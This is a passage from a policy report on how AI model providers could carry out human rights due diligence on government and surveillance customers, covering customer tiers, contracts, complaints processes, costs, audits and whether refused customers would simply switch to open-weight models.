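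The case for the government starts with democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress and the courts can restrain one, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Even if Anthropic's two limits seem modest, another supplier might prohibit the use of its model to help defend a particular ally. An army with many suppliers could end up having to follow a different set of rules for each.

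Thayer also stresses the uncertainty that arises if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The department claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told it to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage limits, and the department can follow a limit agreed in advance without calling the company.

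The case for the company rests on the UN Guiding Principles, which say that the responsibility to respect human rights exists over and above compliance with national law. The law may also have gaps. For instance, US agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and a model can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

Lawfulness is also a poor test for a provider that sells in many countries. The Chinese police officers who asked Claude for lists of dissidents may not have broken any Chinese law. Deferring only to elected governments would not be enough either, since Poland had an elected government when its anti-corruption bureau used Pegasus on the head of the opposition's campaign. A more useful test would be whether an independent court or watchdog can stop the agency, and whether one ever has.

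The democratic argument is a good reason for a government to choose its own tools and suppliers, but a much weaker one for punishing a company that openly states what it will not sell. Congress has given the president powers to compel production in an emergency, and the government would have to justify using them in public and perhaps in court.

The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI defended fall short of human rights standards because their surveillance clauses protect only Americans, and the right to privacy does not depend on nationality. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* accuses such companies of treating users in other countries as acceptable collateral. Microsoft's rule against the mass surveillance of civilians is better in this respect, since Smith says the company applies it in every country.

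### When a government wants the provider's data

Governments also make demands of AI companies without being their customers. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups, has held two discussions on this subject. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises the second, which covered demands for user data and for restrictions on what a model may produce.

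A growing practice is the "reverse search", in which police ask a company who entered a particular prompt instead of asking for information about a known suspect. In one American case, a suspect shared some ChatGPT prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover FBI officer, and the government used them to seek the suspect's identity. Abdalla considers that request, which concerned child safety, appropriately narrow. A repressive government could use the same method to find everyone who asked a model how to organise a strike.

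The requests a provider stores to catch a police contractor breaking its rules could also help the police identify protesters who use the model. A participant in GNI's discussion pointed out that what a government can obtain depends on what a company keeps and whether it can link the data to a user. A provider could therefore store less about ordinary customers than about high-risk ones, and keep names separate from requests. Neither measure would help much against a government that can legally order the company to match the names to the requests again.

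### How secrecy obstructs due diligence

Intelligence agencies are among the customers most likely to need close checks, but they are also the least willing to explain what they do. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, had to rely on leaked documents, vague procurement requests and public statements to investigate how British agencies use AI. It concluded that the agencies probably use AI to map relationships, track people's movements and identify targets, and that British law exempts them from many of the rules that bind other public bodies.

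Secrecy affects every step of due diligence. A provider cannot consult the people at risk if it is not allowed to know who they are, and it cannot track harm if the results are classified. OpenAI's staff with security clearances may see more than outsiders, but they probably could not publicly describe a violation if they found one. The company could threaten to end the contract, but the public might never learn why.

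Privacy International suggests that cloud providers hoped to avoid scrutiny, for example over war crimes, by not finding out how customers used their services. Microsoft's promise of privacy is a better reason for not looking, but it left the company dependent on leaks to learn how its services were being used.

### Leverage over a customer that is also the regulator

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic and the Department of War | OpenAI and the Department of War |
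|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider could see | Its own business records, but not the customer's content | None of the requests | Results from its classifiers, and whatever cleared staff learn |
| What it could stop | Subscriptions to its cloud | Nothing, once it had delivered a model | The cloud service |
| The government's power over the provider | Limited outside Israel | Procurement bans, export controls, powers to compel production | The same as over Anthropic |
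| Other suppliers | Amazon, according to intelligence sources | OpenAI and others | Several competing providers |

Microsoft could disable a foreign customer's subscriptions without risking its position in its home market, but Anthropic faced a government that could affect almost all of its business. Most of the potential damage came from Hegseth's attempt to make private contractors choose between Anthropic and the military. In June the same government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, for different stated reasons.

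The government also wanted Anthropic's product, which gave the company some leverage. Less than two months after Trump's order, news reports cited by Lin said that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. A provider with an ordinary model would have had much less leverage.

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's deal supported this claim, although OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain label and asked it to offer every company the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did investors and several trade associations. These briefs might have influenced the judges, but they did not reduce the department's choice of models. If the leading providers had all insisted on the same two limits before any of them signed, the threat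 to switch suppliers would have been far weaker, though antitrust law might have prevented such an agreement.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also discourage providers from making their limits enforceable. As Henderson describes the majority's rule, a contractor is in danger if it can enforce restrictions that the department dislikes. OpenAI's classifiers fit this description better than Anthropic's written limits did. The department has accepted the classifiers for now, but if they blocked something it considered lawful and urgent, it could argue that OpenAI had become a supply chain risk too.

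Congress could remove this threat. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill under discussion in July would bar the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms. A provider that refused to allow mass surveillance could still lose the contract, but the government would no longer be able to use the label to drive away the provider's other customers.

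## What would a feasible due diligence process look like?

Few API customers could punish a provider the way the Department of War punished Anthropic. With the rest, the difficulty is working out which ones deserve attention. A feasible process would run light automatic checks on every customer, examine a few thousand closely, and keep checking those few thousand after they gain access. A provider could build on checks it already runs. The Danish Institute for Human Rights (2024) describes companies that adapt procedures such as know-your-customer and anti-bribery checks to cover human rights.

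### Sorting customers into tiers

BSR's 2022 study of business software found that the same service can affect human rights very differently depending on who uses it, where and for what. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) therefore recommends closer checks before a sale on high-risk customers, such as law enforcement agencies, which have the power to restrict many rights. OECD Watch criticises the OECD's guidance on AI for not singling out governments as users that might misuse it. A provider should single them out, and should put a police force's contractor in the same risk tier as the police force.

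Work on AI safety suggests two more criteria, the customer's volume of use and the system's capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, apparently Nvidia's, of running KYC checks on "users with high output needs" and capping their requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use the least capable systems anonymously, require registration for stronger ones, and reserve the most capable for vetted organisations and purposes.

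Neither the volume of a customer's use nor the model it requests is a good guide to human rights risk by itself. One police academy student needed very few requests to get a list of ten people to "control", and a contractor can build a tool for tracking protesters with last year's model. Heavy use or a request for the newest model should move a customer up a tier, but light use of an old model should never move a police contractor down.

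| Tier | Typical customers | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A shop with a chatbot; a translation firm | Automatic checks of identity, owners and sanctions lists; one question about purpose | Automatic classifiers |
| Closer | Resellers; very heavy users; makers of software that affects schooling, jobs or benefits | A questionnaire about uses and buyers, which an employee reads | A yearly review |
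| Full | Police, military and intelligence agencies; interior ministries; their contractors; surveillance vendors | Contracts, an interview, advice from people who know the country, and a committee's decision | Stored requests and a review every three months |

A customer's tier can go out of date, so some events should trigger a new review. These might include a new owner, a new government client or a crackdown in the country where the customer works.

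### Questions, contracts and responses

In a full review, the provider asks whose data the system will use, which officers will see the results, what law allows this, and who outside the agency can stop it. Written answers are useful even if it can't verify them all, because the provider can later compare them with the customer's requests.

BSR lists contract terms among the ways a company can use its leverage, and a provider usually has the most leverage before it signs. Contracts should require every customer above the basic tier to report new government clients. Customers in the full tier should also have to use a separate API key for each project, get permission before reselling access, and tell people affected by their decisions which company supplied the model. A secret police force would reject that last term, and its refusal would help the provider decide whether to sign.

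Monitoring these customers conflicts with privacy. BSR recommends handling such conflicts through "counterbalancing", a method inspired by the reasoning of human rights courts. The provider asks whether it can protect the core of the restricted right in some other way, and whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, is necessary, is the least intrusive option and avoids discrimination. Storing requests for a year would probably fail the necessity test for a hospital, but would probably pass it for a police contractor if very few employees could read them.

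BSR also rejects "offsetting", the idea that benefits can cancel out harm to people's rights. A contractor's good work on emergency calls does not make up for the detention of protesters. The provider still has to protect the callers when it cuts the contractor off, so it should plan the exit carefully, but the callers' needs do not justify leaving the protest tool running.

The provider's response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how severe the harm would be. If a classifier flags one odd request, an analyst can ask the customer about it. If a lawyers' association sends statements from people in detention, the provider should block the customer's tool that day and hear the customer's side during the suspension.

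It helps to write such rules before a crisis. Twilio, Okta, Slack and Zendesk all suspended services to the social network Parler over its role in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. According to BSR's 2022 study, such actions by software companies were mostly ad hoc and often based on the companies' own values instead of international standards.

Difficult cases should go to a committee where most members have no stake in the sale, unlike at NSO. BSR's *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025) lists performance incentives among the things a company has to get right. They matter here because a salesperson on commission loses money every time the committee refuses a customer.

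### What the Citizen Lab researchers recommend

Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen made more specific proposals in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), a response to Anthropic's September report. They want providers to track transnational repression as a separate category instead of counting it as ordinary surveillance or propaganda. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

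The researchers advise providers to look for combinations of tasks instead of obvious keywords. The combination they describe is monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics. A marketing firm may do the first two every day, but few customers have an innocent reason to do all four.

Flagging accounts only when they combine several behaviours could reduce false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of honest accounts monitor social media, 5% locate people, 2% infer political views and 1% look for personal weaknesses. If these behaviours were independent, fewer than one honest account in a million would show all four. The real number would be higher because the behaviours are related. An election consultancy, for example, might do three of them for a single client. The method also requires the provider to connect requests over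 weeks, which zero data retention usually prevents.

The researchers also want providers to notify the communities a customer has targeted. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but a Uyghur organiser named in a dossier may never have opened a Claude account. The researchers therefore propose warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

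When a Chinese security bureau asked Claude for the route of a march in Vancouver, a timely warning from Anthropic could have let the organisers change the meeting point or ask the police for protection. But people in the researchers' earlier interviews described how digital threats led to fear, isolation and withdrawal from activism, and a vague warning such as "a government may be watching you" could do the same harm. A useful notice would say which event or group the customer asked about, when they asked, and what people can do.

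The third proposal is to preserve evidence. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net summary, explains that digital repression has sometimes escalated to physical harm and led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. The researchers want providers to keep detailed records of each incident, including the data that points to whoever was responsible. They acknowledge that what to keep depends on local law and is still contested.

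Anthropic's two-year limit on keeping flagged exchanges looks too short to preserve evidence of abuse. French judges charged Amesys ten years after human rights groups complained about its sales to Libya. But a file that proves what a police unit did also contains the names of the people it was looking for, and Abdalla describes the risk that governments can demand such files from a provider. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping long-term records only for confirmed cases and encrypting the victims' names separately.

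### A school software firm

The first of three invented customers is a firm in Leeds that sells homework software to 300 schools. It wants a model to comment on pupils' essays. Automatic checks confirm its registration and owners, and its stated purpose puts it in the tier for closer review. An employee reads the questionnaire and finds a second feature, which would scan essays for signs of self-harm or extremism and alert the school.

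The provider asks for the wording of the alerts, the firm's explanation to parents, and test results for pupils writing in a second language. It approves the essay comments at once. It approves the alerts on two conditions: a trained teacher must read the essay before anyone acts, and the software must not send alerts to the police. The review takes an hour or two.

A pupil may still get into trouble for writing a story about a bomb. The harm could be worse if, a year later, the firm sells the same software to a foreign education ministry that wants to identify pupils whose parents criticise the president. "Essay feedback and safeguarding" would still describe the product accurately, so the provider would be relying on the firm to report its new government client.

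### A reseller with unknown buyers

A company in Singapore resells several models to about 400 buyers. It won't name them, because a provider that knew the names could sell to them directly. Following CSR.dk's guidance on sales partners, the provider first examines how the reseller checks its own customers. It also asks for each buyer's sector and country.

An outside accountant can then inspect a random sample of the buyers' files without giving the provider any names. If 20 of the 400 buyers have false or missing papers, a sample of ten files has only a 40% chance of including at least one of theirs, while a sample of 50 has a chance of more than 90%.

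The files are in order, so the provider agrees to a limited deal. The reseller must attach a separate identifier to each buyer's requests, and it may not serve police, military or intelligence customers, or other resellers, without the provider's permission. If the provider reports serious misuse, the reseller has two days to name the buyer. If the reseller had refused to use identifiers, the provider should have turned it down, because the only way to stop one abusive buyer would have been to cut off all 400.

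In the third month, buyer 217 begins to combine the four tasks on the Citizen Lab researchers' list. The provider blocks that identifier, and the reseller identifies the buyer as a market research company that nobody can find online. The block stops buyer 217, but the same people could return the next week as buyer 403. A dishonest reseller could also have split the buyer's requests across five identifiers from the start, and the provider might have noticed nothing.

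### A contractor for an interior ministry

The last customer is a contractor that wants a model to help build "telecom analysis" for an interior ministry. The application mentions SIM card fraud and stolen phones, which are real problems that police should deal with. Having an interior ministry as a client is enough to put the contractor in the full tier.

The provider asks for the contract, the law on access to call records, a list of every data field the system will use, and the name of whoever approves each search. It looks up the contractor's owners and past tenders, and reads what human rights groups have written about the ministry. It also consults two lawyers and a journalist who know the country and preferably live abroad, without telling them who the contractor is.

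The provider's decision will probably depend on the list of data fields. If the system collects every subscriber's calls and location, and an officer can search for any number without a court order, the provider should refuse, because it would otherwise be helping to build something very like Mali's Lakana 360. But a system that looks for SIM card fraud could work with call counts listed under coded numbers that only the phone company can match to names. The provider could approve that version for three months at a time, store every request, and rule out a private deployment.

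Even then, the ministry could order the phone company to hand over the names. The contractor could also build the harmless part with this provider and the rest with another. If the provider discovered this in the fifth month, it could close the account, but the finished code would keep working.

### Complaints from people who are not customers

People whom police have detained with the help of a model probably don't know which provider to complain to, so a complaints process shared by several providers would suit them better than a separate one at each company. A detained person, or a lawyer or press freedom group acting for them, would file one complaint with an independent body, and each participating provider would then search its own records.

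The complaint form should not require an account or proof of which model was involved. A date, a screenshot and the name of the police tool, contractor or agency might be enough. Providers could start by checking customers in the full tier that serve that agency. Searching everyone's requests for the complainant's name would be simpler, but it would also turn up private messages in which friends had mentioned them.

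Governments would try to abuse the complaints system. An embassy might accuse an exile newspaper of "surveillance" to get its account closed, or an intelligence officer might pose as a victim to find out whether a provider had noticed a contractor's work. So a provider should never close an account based only on a complaint. It could tell complainants by a fixed date that it has investigated and whether it has acted, but it should be careful about confirming who its customers are. This will frustrate genuine victims, who may need the customer's name to sue. A court or the independent body could decide when to release it.

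A provider that contributed to the harm could help remedy it by preserving records for the victims' lawyers, paying for help with digital security, or helping to fund compensation. Giving up the customer's fees would seldom be enough. For example, a contractor that spent $2,000 a month for a year would have paid $24,000, which would be divided among everyone detained because of its tool.

A provider that was only linked to the harm can still do some of this voluntarily. Running the process also benefits the provider because, as BSR points out, a company learns from complaints how its products affect people. Spyware makers learned of most abuses from outsiders, and a model provider that makes it hard to complain loses one of its few sources of information beyond its own logs.

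### What the process would cost

The following rough estimates are for an invented provider with a million accounts, including 20,000 in the closer tier and 5,000 in the full tier. Each employee works 1,700 hours a year.

| Step | Workload in a year | Cost | At scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 1,000,000 accounts at $2 each | $2 million | Cheap |
| Questionnaires | 20,000 at one hour each | 12 people | Fairly cheap |
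| Full reviews | 5,000 at ten hours each | 29 people | Costly |
| Local advice on the most serious cases | 100 at 100 hours each | 6 people | Costly |
| Complaints | 2,000 at five hours each | 6 people | Costly |
| Identifying every end user | Possibly hundreds of millions of people | Not worth estimating | Impossible, and dangerous for some of them |
| Following the model's replies after delivery | Billions of replies | Not worth estimating | Impossible |

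At $200,000 per employee, the feasible steps would cost a little under $13 million a year. That excludes engineering, storage and the investigation of accounts that classifiers flag, but it is small for a provider with billions of dollars in revenue. But ten hours is a short time to review a police agency, and 29 people is far fewer than the roughly 360 that NSO's staffing ratio would imply.

Ansari points out that know-your-customer checks for training a model involve large, identifiable customers and long computing jobs, whereas checks for using a model involve vast numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Questionnaires can't keep up with those requests, so providers need automatic monitoring to identify what their employees should review.

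A start-up with 20 employees could not afford all this. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services* accepts that the number of products and companies makes traditional due diligence "not always feasible", and proposes shared standards and assessments of whole sectors. Ten providers could, for example, jointly pay for one study of a country's surveillance law and then make their own decisions about customers there.

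### Who would check the provider?

A provider could complete all of these steps on paper and still approve every profitable customer. Hussain and Vincent call for regular independent audits that give outsiders enough API access and test cases to judge how a model handles surveillance requests. They also want providers to state which model version is in use so that other researchers can repeat the tests.

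An audit of due diligence would need customer files, the committee's minutes, complaints and a sample of stored requests, because testing a model from outside isn't enough. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues titled *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. Black-box access means an auditor can only send requests and read the replies. If an auditor picks 60 approved customers from the full tier at random and finds no serious mistake, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that tier's approvals contain a serious mistake of the kind the files would reveal. The audit proves much less if the files are false.

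The audit team would also need both human rights and technical expertise. BSR acknowledges that human rights assessments tend to be qualitative and are not technical assessments. A human rights lawyer might miss a broken classifier, and an engineer might not see why a ministry's answers are evasive. The auditor should not depend on the provider for repeat business, so an industry fund that pays and assigns auditors would be better than letting each provider choose its own.

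No audit of this kind seems to be compulsory yet. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* also cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its full name includes "Independent Evaluation". If Congress takes up the bill, human rights groups could ask lawmakers to include customer due diligence in it. Otherwise, an evaluator of frontier risks might examine only the model and not its customers.

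Providers can also check one another to some extent. In its September report, Anthropic (2026) describes how OpenAI passed on a tip about people who had returned to its platform after a ban. Anthropic investigated, found a network in Kenya that was using Claude to write political posts for fake accounts, and removed the account behind it. This case concerned propaganda, but the same kind of warning would work for cases of surveillance.

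Shared warnings can spread mistakes too. If one provider wrongly labels an exile group's research tool as surveillance, the group could lose access everywhere in a day. Technology companies have faced this problem with Lantern, a programme through which they exchange signals about accounts involved in child sexual exploitation. BSR assessed Lantern's effect on human rights and cites that work as an example of counterbalancing. As a simple safeguard, model providers could share the evidence behind a warning and let each company make its own decision, with its own appeal process.

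### Would refused customers simply go elsewhere?

Many customers refused by one provider would move to another. When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's storage, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move to Amazon. A police contractor refused by four of the five largest providers could still use the fifth. Customers can also run an open-weight model without any provider, and train it further until it stops refusing requests. Ansari cites work by Alexander, who argues that highly capable open-weight models make controls on computing power partly obsolete, and by Gomes, who warns that restricting access to such models may only move the risk elsewhere.

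By late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Customers seem willing to go to some trouble to use the better models. The Malian platform writes its dossiers with a local model, but the consultant used Claude to design the system and write most of its code. Even Moonshot, which has its own models, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude.

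The gap between open-weight and proprietary models matters more for harder work. Sorting social media posts by political opinion is fairly easy, and an open-weight model can probably do it well enough. Building a reliable interception platform for three mobile networks is much harder, so a refusal would hinder the customer more. But if open-weight models are eight months behind, a customer that a provider turns away today can download a comparable model in eight months.

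A short delay can still be valuable when the harm depends on timing. If the contractor needs two weeks to connect a new model, police may not find the organisers before Saturday's march. The Chinese religious affairs desk used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. If it produced 3,000 and lost ten days, about 1,000 would be late, and officials might lose interest in some of them. A two-week delay makes little difference to a national surveillance system that will run for a decade.

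Losing a capable model can also force an agency to employ more people. Without AI, the religious affairs desk would have to rehire some of its former analysts. The agency would have to pay them, and any of them might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. An open-weight model reduces this effect, but the agency still needs someone to install and maintain it.

The effects of public exposure can outlast the delay caused by denying a customer access. When Anthropic published its findings on S2T, it gave other providers a name to look for and people in Iran and the Gulf a reason to be suspicious of new online friends. A quiet refusal at sign-up provides neither, since the next provider sees only a new applicant. Providers should therefore tell each other about refusals over serious concerns as well as bans, although a refusal usually rests on weaker evidence.

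A ministry that loses access to a provider's API may switch to an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody can monitor it. A provider might therefore want to keep an abusive customer and watch it. Doing so for a few days may be defensible if investigators are tracing linked accounts and can block the harmful replies in the meantime. After that, the provider would be knowingly helping with the surveillance in order to study it. The people under surveillance would be unlikely to accept the argument that another company would have helped anyway, and the UN Guiding Principles make no exception on those grounds.
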